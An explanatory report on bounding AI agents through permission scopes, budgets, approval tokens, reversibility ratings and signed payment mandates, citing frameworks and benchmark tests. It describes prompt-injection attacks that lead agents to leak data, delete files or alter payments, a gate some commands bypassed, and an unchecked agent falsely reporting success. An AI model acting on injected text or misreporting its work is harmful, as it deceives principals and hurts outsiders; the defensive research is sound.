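# Limiting what autonomous AI agents may do to people and markets: permissions, budgets, monitoring and recourse

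## What the limits apply to and where they are enforced

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a payment service, a mailbox or a trading interface. Companies use agents to buy goods, trade, answer customers and decide who can access an account. Operators can limit agents by specifying which actions they may take, capping the money and computation they may use, and stopping them when they get out of control. Recourse is a way for someone an agent has harmed to get money back or have a decision reversed.

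### The working loop

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and proposes an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next action. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The model reads each photo, pulls out the amount and the vendor, picks a category and submits the claim through the company's expense system. If that system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the flag goes back to the model, which may ask whether to look up the expense policy before trying again.

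Automation of this kind is old, but Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that the new part is when the behaviour gets decided. A conventional trading program follows a strategy that analysts wrote beforehand, whereas a current agent receives a goal in ordinary language and decides what to do while it runs, using tools and without anyone having written a complete model of the task. Before deployment, reviewers can inspect the system that will generate plans but not a finished plan, so controls have to apply to each action as it comes up.

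### Four powers and the people they touch

Four powers of agents matter most here, and each has an everyday form:

- **Trading:** an agent sells shares from a saver's account when the price drops.
- **Persuading:** a gym's agent writes to a member who wants to cancel and talks her into staying.
- **Coordinating:** one agent books flights for a conference, another books the rooms, and the two settle the dates between them.
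- **Restricting access:** a bank's agent blocks a customer's card after an unusual purchase.

The saver, the gym, the conference organiser and the bank are principals, the people or organisations an agent acts for. The gym member and the card holder are outsiders. The agent affects them, but they do not run or instruct it. A principal can choose the agent's tools, set its permissions and switch it off, while an outsider can do none of this and may not know that an agent is involved.

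### Ability, authority and autonomy

What a model can do, what it is authorised to do and how much it does without asking are separate matters. According to Foster, an agent that can send an email, spend money or delete a database does not automatically have authority to do so for every goal; its authority comes from the principal.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. This is different from power. An agent that runs unattended in the background all day has a lot of autonomy, but it has very little power if its only tool is a calculator. Giving an agent dozens of tools makes it powerful, even if it has little autonomy because it asks for feedback as it works.

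Developers apply these limits separately. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) describes the practices of 35 developers. Seven required users to confirm or revise an agent's actions, and eight restricted which tools the agent could reach or how it could use them. Fourteen checked whether the agent had done its task correctly, which controls quality more than it limits what the agent can do.

### Five roles for the user

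The essay by Feng and colleagues, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, sorts agents into five levels by the role the user keeps. It illustrates all five with one example, in which the model, the tools and the request for a research report on generative AI stay the same.

| Level | User's role | How the work divides | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent offers search terms, summaries and code | Full control of the work |
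| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and each takes some of the tasks | The user can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks for preferences and expert knowledge | The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a login, a missing key or a sign-off | Approval or refusal at those stops |
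| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report | An activity log and an emergency off-switch |

Since the model and the tools stay the same from row to row, the essay concludes that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Usage data give this some support. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops. The longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth, without the jumps at each model release that one would expect if it depended on capability alone.

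The same data complicate the claim, though, because the developer picks only the starting level of autonomy and users then change it. New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. To keep the level fixed, Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which a third party would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its tools and environment. The certificate would need renewing if the agent gained a new tool.

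The essay defines a "user" as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so an agent at level 4 could receive all its approvals from another agent. Every level describes the relation between an agent and its user, so outsiders such as the customer with the blocked card have no role at any level.

### Requests and limits

Suppose a company wants someone to check large expense claims. It can instruct the agent in its prompt to flag any claim over a hundred dollars, or it can program the expense system to reject any such claim that lacks a manager's confirmation. Anthropic's term for the instructions and guardrails around a model, the "harness", covers both, but only the second is a limit. The model weighs the prompt together with everything else it reads, and usually complies. The expense system applies its rule whatever the model writes. This makes it an enforcement point, meaning software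 outside the model that permits or refuses each action before it takes effect.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) why better wording cannot make a prompt an enforceable limit. A language model enforces no boundary between instructions and data, so text it reads while working can change what it does. Databases once had a comparable weakness, which engineers removed by separating commands from data. David C doubts that an equivalent fix exists for language models and advises developers to constrain the system's actions with deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code with fixed rules. One such rule reduces an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, so an agent reading a stranger's email could do no more than the stranger could.

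In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) ran a small test of such checks on an agent in a business application that holds clients, tasks and invoices. They switched the checks on or off while keeping the model and prompt the same. With the checks on, a user without permission to delete clients could ask for a deletion, but the model's list of available actions didn't include it. When a user asked to update John's phone number and the database held three Johns, the software returned all three and waited.

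The agent completed 23 of 25 tasks this way, with no unsafe action. Without the checks it completed 17, partly because the model retried after uninformative errors or falsely reported success. Two changes also went to the wrong record. The application's own permission checks, which stayed on throughout, stopped three unauthorised actions but let these two through because the user was entitled to edit clients and the requests were well formed. Permission checks cannot tell which of two clients named John the user meant. The system's developers ran the test themselves, in a single application, on scenarios they had picked to provoke failures. They also turned all the checks off at once, so the result does not show how much each one contributed.

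The idea of placing limits outside the actor is about fifty years old. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out the principle of least privilege, which holds that a program should have only the permissions its job needs, to limit the damage from an error or attack. The paper's glossary also defines a precursor to the approval prompt, the "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before getting access and that leaves room for human judgement.

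The same glossary defines a "capability" as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to use something. The term "capability envelope" keeps this older sense of permission, rather than skill, and means the explicit set of actions, resources and combinations that an agent is allowed.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. Foster points out that existing systems tie permission to a user's identity and to single operations, whereas an agent needs permission that depends on its goal and that it can pass on to other agents. Also, if the agent plans as it runs, nobody knows in advance exactly which privileges the job will need.

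### What can be undone

How strict an enforcement point should be depends a good deal on whether anyone can take the action back. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives short definitions. An action *a* is reversible if it has an inverse *a*⁻¹ such that doing the one and then the other leaves the world as it was:

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id

An action is reversible if an exact inverse exists, as with renaming a private file. It is compensable if no exact inverse exists but some further action brings the world into an acceptable state, as when a shop refunds a mistaken purchase minus a return fee. It is irreversible if no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive, as with sending a confidential letter to the wrong person. Where money is at stake, whether an action is compensable depends on whether someone can measure the loss and repay it. Compensating steps come from database design, and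 *POLAR* (2026) traces their use in agents to the "saga" pattern that Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987, in which a system that fails partway through a long job runs a counter-step for each step already done.

True reversibility asks for more than an undo button. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

1. A full record of the earlier state exists.
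2. The principal can write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Deleting a public post fails the third condition, because people who read it still know what was in it. Undoing an action can also cause damage. For example, restoring the saved copy of a shared file erases anything a colleague has added since the copy was saved.

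Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 agent tools on a five-level scale and put 115 of them (21.5%) in the least recoverable class. These ratings are uncertain. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample with AI assistance, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the originals and 67 were higher.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly grades financial actions by how reversible they are. It classes drafting a memo as fully reversible, blocking a card or trading within a cancellation window as partially reversible, and releasing a wire transfer as irreversible. A bank can quickly unblock a card, but that does not undo the harm to a customer who could not pay for her train home.

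Irreversible actions seem to be rare so far. Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) made by its business customers' systems, and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. It also found that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. However, Anthropic classified the calls with its own model, which tended to report human involvement where there was none. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can test a change before they release it, so the figures are weak evidence about agents that trade or close accounts.

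### How much autonomy to allow

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the more control people cede to an agent, the greater the risk to people. They rank systems by how much the model controls the program's flow. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on it. At successively higher levels, the model picks a branch, chooses tools, and decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. They object to this last level, which they define as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints". At the lower levels, developers control the code that the agent can reach and can, for instance, block contact with third parties. An agent that writes its own code can act in ways that no developer foresaw. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported over 2,000 Soviet missiles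 heading for North America and it took people comparing separate warning systems to find the mistake.

The argument rests on a review of research and product claims, not on measurements of harm at each level, and the boundary of the top level is blurry. Claude Code already writes and runs code, which would put it at the top of the scale, but it works within permissions and the definition of the top level rules out such constraints. A trading agent that has three fixed tools and never consults anyone falls short of "fully autonomous" for Mitchell and colleagues but could be a level 5 agent for Feng and colleagues. The level 5 description is more useful to whoever is on the other side of the agent's trades.

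Mitchell and colleagues also report the case for full autonomy. Some researchers think fully autonomous systems would help explain human intelligence or offset human error, and supporters of artificial general intelligence expect large economic gains from systems that might be fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even then.

Others hold that bounded autonomy captures most of the benefit. With all its checks on, the agent that Sohail and Haider tested worked about 13 times faster than a person, although they took the human times from industry benchmarks rather than timing people themselves. Feng and colleagues think that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, except in closed environments and for material so complex that a user's intervention would make the result worse. Mitchell and colleagues also prefer semi-autonomous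 systems, so they disagree with this side less than their paper's title suggests.

There is still disagreement about how humans should control agents. Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that they add friction without necessarily adding safety. Its experienced users approve fewer individual actions than new users but interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Feng and colleagues also worry that bored approvers will approve actions without checking them. But Anthropic sells agents, and its evidence comes mostly from programmers. Interrupting an agent is useful while its last action can still be undone, but it is too late after a wire transfer.

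This favours prior approval for irreversible actions and lighter supervision for the rest. By Anthropic's estimate, fewer than one call in a hundred would then need approval. A cautious classifier would require approval far more often. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs through their own gate and found that it would have stopped for approval 1,904 times.

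## Capability envelopes: defining what an agent may do

Software can enforce a capability envelope only if the envelope is written as data that the software can compare with each proposed action. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) presents one of the more complete ways to do this. Its model also covers agents that delegate work to other agents, and Muruaga implemented the model in software and tested it.

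### The four parts of a scope

Muruaga calls the envelope a scope and writes it as four sets:

S = (R, A, D, X)

- *R* lists the resources the agent may touch, such as an order database.
- *A* lists the types of action it may take, such as reading or refunding.
- *D* lists the classes of data it may handle, such as order details.
- *X* lists the combinations of action types that may not occur in the same session, even though *A* permits each of them alone.

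The first three are ordinary permission lists. The fourth resembles the old office rule that the person who enters an invoice may not also approve its payment.

Someone also has to assign each of the agent's tools to exactly one action type. The rules in *A* and *X* apply to types, so if emailing a customer and emailing a supplier both count as "send", *X* cannot forbid one after a certain action without also forbidding the other.

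### Passing authority to another agent

When an agent delegates part of its job, the software combines the parent's scope S₁ with the scope S₂ that someone has written for the sub-agent's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The sub-agent's scope keeps a resource, action type or data class only if both scopes contain it, and keeps a forbidden combination if either scope contains it. The sub-agent therefore can't receive a permission that its parent lacks, and it inherits all of its parent's prohibitions. The same rules apply if it delegates in turn, so authority can never grow along a chain of delegation. Muruaga proves a similar result for numerical budgets.

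This works only if software outside the model does the calculation and every action goes through the enforcement point. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) proves that a gate of this kind holds whatever the model writes, provided that no action can reach a tool by another route, an assumption called "complete mediation". Real systems do not always meet that assumption. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) found that one agent framework could run some commands without sending them through the paper's gate.

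The same rule can apply to the person at the top of the chain. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes allowing a request only if both the user and the agent have permission for it. A trainee who may not issue refunds then cannot have an agent issue one, even if the agent has that permission.

### A refund passed to a sub-agent

Suppose a shop's customer-service agent may read orders, issue refunds and take a few related actions. It delegates a complaint about a broken lamp to a returns agent. The shop has already written a scope for the returns role, and the software combines that scope with the customer-service agent's permissions.

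| | Customer-service agent | Returns role | What the returns agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources (*R*) | Orders, payments, customer accounts | Orders, payments, warehouse stock | Orders, payments |
| Actions (*A*) | Read, refund, replace, change address, close account | Read, refund, replace, change address, restock | Read, refund, replace, change address |
| Data (*D*) | Order details, contact details | Order details, stock levels | Order details |
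| Forbidden combinations (*X*) | Refund + replace | Change address + replace | Refund + replace; change address + replace |

The returns agent then makes six requests, in this order:

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the lamp order | Passes | Both scopes permit it |
| Refund the lamp | Passes | Both scopes permit it |
| Send a replacement lamp | Refused | The session already contains a refund |
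| Look up the customer's phone number | Refused | The returns role does not cover contact details |
| Close the customer's account | Refused | The parent may do this, but the returns role does not include it |
| Put the lamp back in stock | Refused | The role includes it, but the parent had no such permission to pass on |

A customer with a broken lamp may get a refund or a replacement, but not both. A check that looks at one request at a time will miss the duplication because each request is acceptable on its own. The enforcement point therefore records the action types used in the session and compares every new request with that record. The record covers the whole delegation chain, so if the customer-service agent had sent a replacement before delegating, the enforcement point would have refused the returns agent's refund.

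The rule can block legitimate requests because it applies to types of action, not to particular orders. For example, a customer who wants a refund for a lamp and a replacement for a mug cannot get both in one session. Muruaga allows for this by letting whoever starts the session declare its purpose in advance. If the declaration explicitly permits both actions in a forbidden pair, the ban on that pair does not apply in that session. The agent cannot change the declaration later, but a shop that always declares "refunds and replacements" to avoid complaints would lose the rule's protection.

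### Writing the list of forbidden combinations

Under three assumptions, Muruaga proves that the gate prevents every outcome on a list of bad outcomes. Each outcome must require a specific pair of action types, *X* must contain such a pair for each outcome, and the gate must check requests one at a time. For one of the outcomes to happen, the agent would have to carry out both actions in some pair in *X*. But the gate would refuse the second, because the record would already contain the first.

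The third assumption matters when several agents work at once. If one sub-agent asked to refund the lamp while another asked to replace it, and the gate checked both requests against the same empty record, both would pass.

The conclusion is not far from the assumptions, so the protection depends mostly on how good the list is. To write it, Muruaga sorts the tools into action types, lists the outcomes to prevent, works out the shortest series of actions that leads to each, and forbids a pair from that series. For outcomes that take three or more steps, he forbids the ordered sequence. He then calculates how complete the list is:

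coverage = (listed outcomes that the rules block) ÷ (all listed outcomes)

The score can be misleading because the formula counts only the outcomes that someone thought to list. For a set of simulated office tasks, his rules had the maximum coverage of 1.0, yet four harmful file deletions got through because *X* did not contain the pair "read" and "delete". Adding the missing pair would block those deletions, but it would also prevent an agent that had read one file from deleting a different one in the same session.

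The lists are short: Muruaga needed three to nine pairs for each area of work, and at most eight longer sequences. With so few entries, each one matters. Removing one pair raised the rate of data theft on InjecAgent, a public benchmark, from 0% to 39.9%. Muruaga concedes that different security teams might write different lists for the same system.

### The check before each action

When the agent proposes an action, the software tests six conditions:

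1. The agent is a known member of the delegation chain.
2. The action, resource and data class fall within its scope, the action completes no forbidden combination, and the budgets have room for it.
3. The request belongs to the current task and the current version of the rules.
4. If the action is serious enough to need approval, the agent has a valid one.
5. The log is available to record the action.
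6. The action fits the declared purpose of the session.

The software blocks the action if any condition fails or if it lacks the information to test one. Because of the fifth condition, the agent stops working when the log is down. This inconveniences the shop, but it ensures that every executed action has a record for anyone who later disputes it.

The sixth condition is narrower than the scope. The returns agent's scope covers all orders, but its declared purpose might cover only the lamp order, so it could not read the order of the customer's neighbour. The operator chooses how strictly to apply this condition. If an action falls outside the declared purpose, the software refuses it in "strict" mode, allows it but logs it in more detail in "warn" mode, and allows it but flags it in "audit" mode. Muruaga suggests starting with one of the lenient modes until the declarations are good enough.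 Until then, the sixth condition is used only to monitor the agent and does not limit it.

On an otherwise idle laptop, 99% of the checks finished within 0.24 milliseconds, excluding network delays and the model's running time.

### Approval for one exact call

To decide which actions need a person's approval, the software calculates an impact score:

*I*(*a*) = *w*₁ · irreversibility(*a*) + *w*₂ · reach(*a*) + *w*₃ · sensitivity(*a*)

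Each factor runs from 0 to 1. Reach is how much the action could affect (Muruaga's term is "blast radius"), and sensitivity is how sensitive the data involved is. The action needs approval if the score exceeds a threshold θ. Suppose the shop sets the weights to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and the threshold to 0.5. A refund rated 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 scores 0.28 and goes ahead. Closing an account, rated 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, scores 0.68 and waits for a manager's approval.

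Muruaga suggests choosing a threshold at which fewer than 1% of actions wrongly go ahead without approval and fewer than 15% need approval. The 15% limit is far above the 0.8% of calls that Anthropic classed as irreversible, so approvals could still take people a lot of time.

When a manager approves the closure, they issue a token containing a hash, a short code that the software computes from the action type, the target and the parameters. If any of these changes, the code no longer matches, so approval to close Ms Lee's account can't be used to close Mr Ortiz's. The token also expires and works only once, in one session. Lo and colleagues likewise tie each approval to a single operation.

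Some products use looser approvals. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the settings of CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent. Approval to edit files lasts for a whole session, and approval to run a command can be permanent for that command or project. This reduces approval fatigue, but users end up approving calls they have not seen. CodeBuddy prompts the user again if a later command resembles an approved one but looks riskier, though this safeguard works only if CodeBuddy detects the risk.

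### Permissions that vary with the setting

In Muruaga's model, the deployer rates each kind of action in advance, and the scope does not depend on amounts. A $4,000 refund for a $40 lamp would be the same kind of action as a correct refund, so the scope would not stop it, though a budget might.

Podala Narasimha gives an example of a rule about amounts for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system companies use to run programs across many servers. An ordinary permission either lets an agent change how many copies of a program are running or does not. Podala Narasimha adds a limit on the number requested, so the agent may reduce the copies from ten to three but not to zero, which would shut the program down. A shop could similarly permit refunds only up to the price paid. Writing such rules requires knowing which values are dangerous for each tool, and Podala Narasimha reports no measurements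 of how well the rules work.

Permissions can also depend on the task and the project. Podala Narasimha recommends granting them per task instead of per product, so that the same agent gets read-only access to diagnose a fault and broader access to repair it. Tencent lets users loosen CodeBuddy's approval requirements for a prototype and tighten them for a project that holds passwords or customer data.

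Another rule limits what a single session may combine. Podala Narasimha credits the programmer Simon Willison with popularising it and Meta with formalising it as the "Agents Rule of Two". Serious harm usually requires a session to combine exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to communicate with the outside or change something. A session with only two of these can do less damage, and a person should approve any task that needs all three. But much customer service needs all three, because the agent reads letters from strangers, sees their orders and pays out money. The shop would have to split the work between agents or keep a person involved.

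### How well the scopes worked in tests

Muruaga's evaluation covers 3,154 test instances. Of these, 949 measured how much ordinary work an agent could still do under the checks, and the rest measured protection or tested the rules. The main results come from AgentDojo, a public benchmark with simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. For the protection tests he assumed the model was already compromised, so those results measure the gate and not the model's judgement.

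| Outcome | Harmful attempts that succeeded without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | 75–100%, depending on the area of work | 0% |
| Destruction, such as deleting files | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, such as changing a scheduled payment | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Leakage usually takes two steps, reading something and sending it out, and *X* is good at catching this pattern. Manipulation often takes one step, which can look just like the task. For example, if the user asks for a calendar entry, a harmful calendar entry is the same type of action. Of the 18 harmful attempts that got past the gate, 14 were of this kind, and the other four were the file deletions the list had missed.

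InjecAgent shows the same weakness more clearly. It includes 510 attacks meant to make the agent do direct harm, and 60.4% of them succeeded. Each needed only a single action, which the scope permitted. Muruaga acknowledges that his model has this limit. It controls which types of action an agent may use and in which combinations, but a permitted action can still be the wrong one.

The checks also kept the agent from completing some legitimate tasks. Its completion rate fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved the actions that needed approval, and by 13.9 points when the gate refused them. In the stricter setting, the rate fell by only 4 points for travel tasks, but from 68.8% to 50.0% for banking tasks.

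One independent researcher, Muruaga, designed the model, wrote the software, chose the rules and ran the tests. The code and data are public, and other researchers wrote the three main benchmarks, so people can check the results. But before the final runs, Muruaga corrected rules that wrongly blocked normal tasks, which may have fitted the rules to these benchmarks. Nobody has published results from a real company using the system.

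The tests don't show that forbidden combinations work better than other rules, either. Muruaga used AgentDojo to compare his system with Progent, an earlier one that checks tool names and arguments against policies. The Progent policies in this comparison were hand-written. Both systems stopped every harmful attempt in the areas he could compare, and Progent completed slightly more tasks.

### Hand-written and learned scopes

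Writing a scope for every task is a lot of work, so Sidik and Rokach, of Ben-Gurion University, tried to have software learn them. Their system, AgentWarden, works mainly with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that makes all its tools available in every session. They measure the excess with a ratio:

SER = tools the agent used ÷ tools available to it

An agent that uses one of its 15 tools to summarise a document has a ratio of 0.067. A ratio of 1 would mean that it used every tool it had.

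AgentWarden guesses the type of task from the user's first message and then decides which of 17 tools to make available. It learns this by trial and error, using a score:

score = *U* − 0.3 · (1 − SER) − 5 · *P*

*U* is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, and *P* is the number of tool calls that a separate safety check blocked. The penalty is therefore small for unused tools and large for blocked calls.

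In a comparison on 100 tasks, the average ratio was 0.078 with no limits, 0.177 with hand-written rules and 0.227 with the learned policy. The agent used about one tool in every condition, but the learned policy made an average of 4.5 tools available, compared with 5.8 under the hand-written rules. Most of the improvement came from having any limits at all, and learning raised the ratio by a further 28% over the hand-written rules.

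The learned policy then failed in more realistic testing. Both trained versions offered the agent only memory search for every type of task, including writing code. Sidik and Rokach blame training that rewarded a high ratio in a simulated environment instead of in real sessions. AgentWarden now detects this failure and returns to the hand-written rules. Sidik and Rokach also set some limits that training cannot change. For example, the policy can never offer the tools that start other agents, and only highly trusted users can get the tool that runs system commands.

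Removing unneeded tools did little for safety on AgentDojo, reducing the share of harmful attempts that succeeded from 90.3% to 88.9%. Sidik and Rokach explain that their system governs tool calls, whereas these attempts work through the text an agent reads. Another likely reason is that the tools a task needs are often enough to cause harm. The result isn't directly comparable with Muruaga's because Sidik and Rokach let the model choose its own actions.

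Other researchers teach the model to prefer weaker tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) does this with prompt instructions and with further training, which teaches a model to retry a failed tool before using a more powerful one. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), training raised the rate at which a model completed its tasks safely by 34.12 percentage points over the untrained model, which had received the same rules. The paper warns that such training cannot guarantee anything and that permission gates should still restrict the model.

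Learning could still be useful for suggesting a narrower scope for a person to review, but AgentWarden's collapse is a good reason not to let learning set the outer boundary.

### What Singapore asks of deployers

Governments have started to ask for such envelopes. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, says in its press release *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that the minister announced IMDA's framework at Davos on 22 January 2026. In *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, the law firm CMS describes the framework as a best-practice guide. IMDA published version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

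Under the framework, organisations should limit an agent's access to tools and data, its autonomy, and its area of impact. Access should follow the principle of least privilege, so an agent gets only what its task requires. For example, a coding agent that already has the current software documentation may not need general web search. Organisations can reduce autonomy by making the agent follow a fixed procedure. To limit the area of impact, they should have a way to take a faulty agent offline and should keep risky work, such as running code, in a closed environment.

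In its framework, IMDA prefers fixed rules to prompts, so an organisation should make a forbidden tool impossible to call. Tools should accept only strictly formatted input, and an agent should not be able to change sensitive databases unless its task strictly requires it. IMDA asks for more monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable.

Each agent should have its own verifiable identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Its authority should last only for a set time or session, and the person who grants it should not be able to give the agent more authority than they have. The framework also says that authority should generally be "non-transferable". An organisation could comply and still let agents delegate by having its own software issue each sub-agent a new, narrower scope, as Muruaga's software does, so that no agent passes on its own scope.

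An agent should get a person's approval before it takes a high-stakes or irreversible action, or an unusual one such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal. Users may set limits of their own, such as a purchase amount above which the agent must ask. If nobody is available to approve an action, the default should be to refuse it.

Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office software, set an agent's permissions by rating each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample of them every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the repair. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to security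 settings.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, applies a separate envelope to each month's payroll. The human resources director signs a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the categories of expenses it may accept and the most it may pay out. Secure hardware outside the agent blocks anything else. The agent cannot leak salaries or bank details because it receives only reference codes.

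The companies supplied these accounts themselves. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but does not report how often its agent makes mistakes. The accounts therefore show that such limits are practical, but not that they are sufficient. IMDA accepts that some risk will always remain and leaves each organisation to decide whether it is tolerable. The customers and employees who would bear much of that risk have no formal part in the decision.

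## Signed mandates for agents that spend money

Online payment systems assume the person who pays is also the person who clicks "buy". When an agent pays, the shop and the bank need a way to know what its principal allowed. A mandate is a signed, machine-readable statement of what an agent may buy, from whom, for how much and until when. It works much like a capability envelope, but other companies can check it, whereas Muruaga's scopes run in the operator's own software.

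The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for such mandates. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops secure login standards.

### The parties and the two mandates

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines five roles:

- **Shopping agent:** finds products, fills the cart and makes the purchase.
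- **Trusted surface:** shows the user a mandate on a screen and collects their consent. It may not use a language model.
- **Credential provider:** supplies the means of payment, as a digital wallet does.
- **Merchant:** sells the goods and sets the price.
- **Merchant payment processor:** handles the payment for the merchant.

One company can play several of these roles, or even all of them.

There are two mandates because the parties need to know different things. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor. Both eventually contain a hash of the cart that the merchant signed, so nobody can use the payment mandate to pay for a different cart. The split also hides the user's limit from the merchant when it sets its price, although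 a careless agent could still reveal the limit while bargaining.

Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate contains constraints that the user signs before there is a final cart, while a closed mandate covers one purchase at its final price. If the user is present, they see the finished cart and sign the closed mandates themselves. If they will be away, they sign open mandates and the agent later signs the closed ones.

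AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably stop hostile text from misleading an agent, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. All checks must run in deterministic code, even if the merchant uses a language model to talk to customers. Each company that checks a mandate therefore runs its own enforcement point.

### A purchase made while the user is away

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample data for a pair of gold trainers that costs $199. If the user is away, the purchase goes like this:

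1. The user asks for the trainers. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate for one pair from a named merchant, and an open payment mandate for up to $200.
2. The trusted surface shows both drafts to the user, who approves them with a fingerprint, for example. It then signs them. The mandates include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
3. The user leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs it.
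4. The agent writes closed mandates for this cart and signs them with its own key.
5. The credential provider receives both payment mandates, open and closed. It checks the signatures and confirms that the amount and the payee fit the constraints, then issues a payment token.
6. The merchant receives the token and both checkout mandates. It checks that the cart is the one it signed and that the goods fit the constraints, then starts the payment.
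7. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this cart and processes the payment.
8. The processor signs a receipt for the payment, and the merchant signs one for the order.

A party must treat any constraint it does not recognise as failed. The merchant can then ask the user to return to approve the finished cart. It can also ask for this approval when it is unsure that it can supply what the user wants.

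The mandates and receipts together are evidence of what the user approved and what each party saw. The specification does not settle who bears the loss in a dispute.

Some of the protection still depends on the company that provides the agent. In one version of AP2, that company signs the mandate on the user's behalf, so the merchant has to trust that the company asked the user. The specification forbids an agent to use the same open mandate for a second cart until it has a receipt rejecting the first, but the agent's own software has to enforce this. Credential providers and card networks may reject overlapping purchases but don't have to. The agent also drafts the mandates, so if it misunderstands the request, the user has to notice the mistake before approving them.

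### The constraints a mandate can carry

The specification defines these constraints:

| Constraint | Mandate | What the check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants | Checkout | The seller is on the list |
| Items | Checkout | The cart contains the listed goods in the right quantities |
| Amount range | Payment | The price is no higher than the maximum and no lower than any minimum |
| Budget | Payment | All purchases under the mandate stay within a total |
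| Recurrence | Payment | Purchases are far enough apart and do not exceed a maximum number |
| Payees | Payment | The recipient of the money is on the list |
| Payment instruments | Payment | The card or account is on the list |
| Payment initiation services | Payment | The company that starts the payment is on the list |
| Execution date | Payment | The payment falls between two dates |
| Reference | Payment | The payment belongs to the matching checkout mandate |

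Either mandate can include a separate expiry field. The specification recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task. The mandates for the trainers last one hour.

The budget is for repeated purchases. If the agent has already spent *s* under the mandate and now wants to spend *a*, the purchase passes only if the total stays within the budget *B*:

*s* + *a* ≤ *B*

Checking this requires a running total of earlier purchases, whereas a check of the amount range only needs the current one.

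The items check is stricter than a list of permitted goods. Each entry in the mandate gives one or more acceptable products and a quantity. The software finds *F*, the largest number of units in the cart that it can match to entries, using each unit once. The cart passes only if

*F* = units the mandate requires = units in the cart

Suppose the mandate asks for one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. A cart with red shoes and socks passes. A cart with only the red shoes fails because the socks are missing, and a cart with socks and both red and blue shoes fails because it holds an extra pair of shoes. The same check would stop an agent from adding insurance the user did not ask for, if the merchant lists it as a separate item.

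### A quiet hotel room under $250

Most everyday requests are vaguer than an order for trainers. If a user asks an agent for "a quiet hotel room under $250", only part of the request, such as the price limit, can become a rule.

| Part of the request | Checkable rule | Who checks it | What the agent still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| "under $250" | Maximum amount of $249.99 | Credential provider | Whether a cheaper room would be better value |
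| "hotel" | List of permitted hotels | Merchant | Which hotels to propose for the list, and which one to book |
| "room" | One unit from a list of rooms | Merchant | Which of the listed rooms to book |
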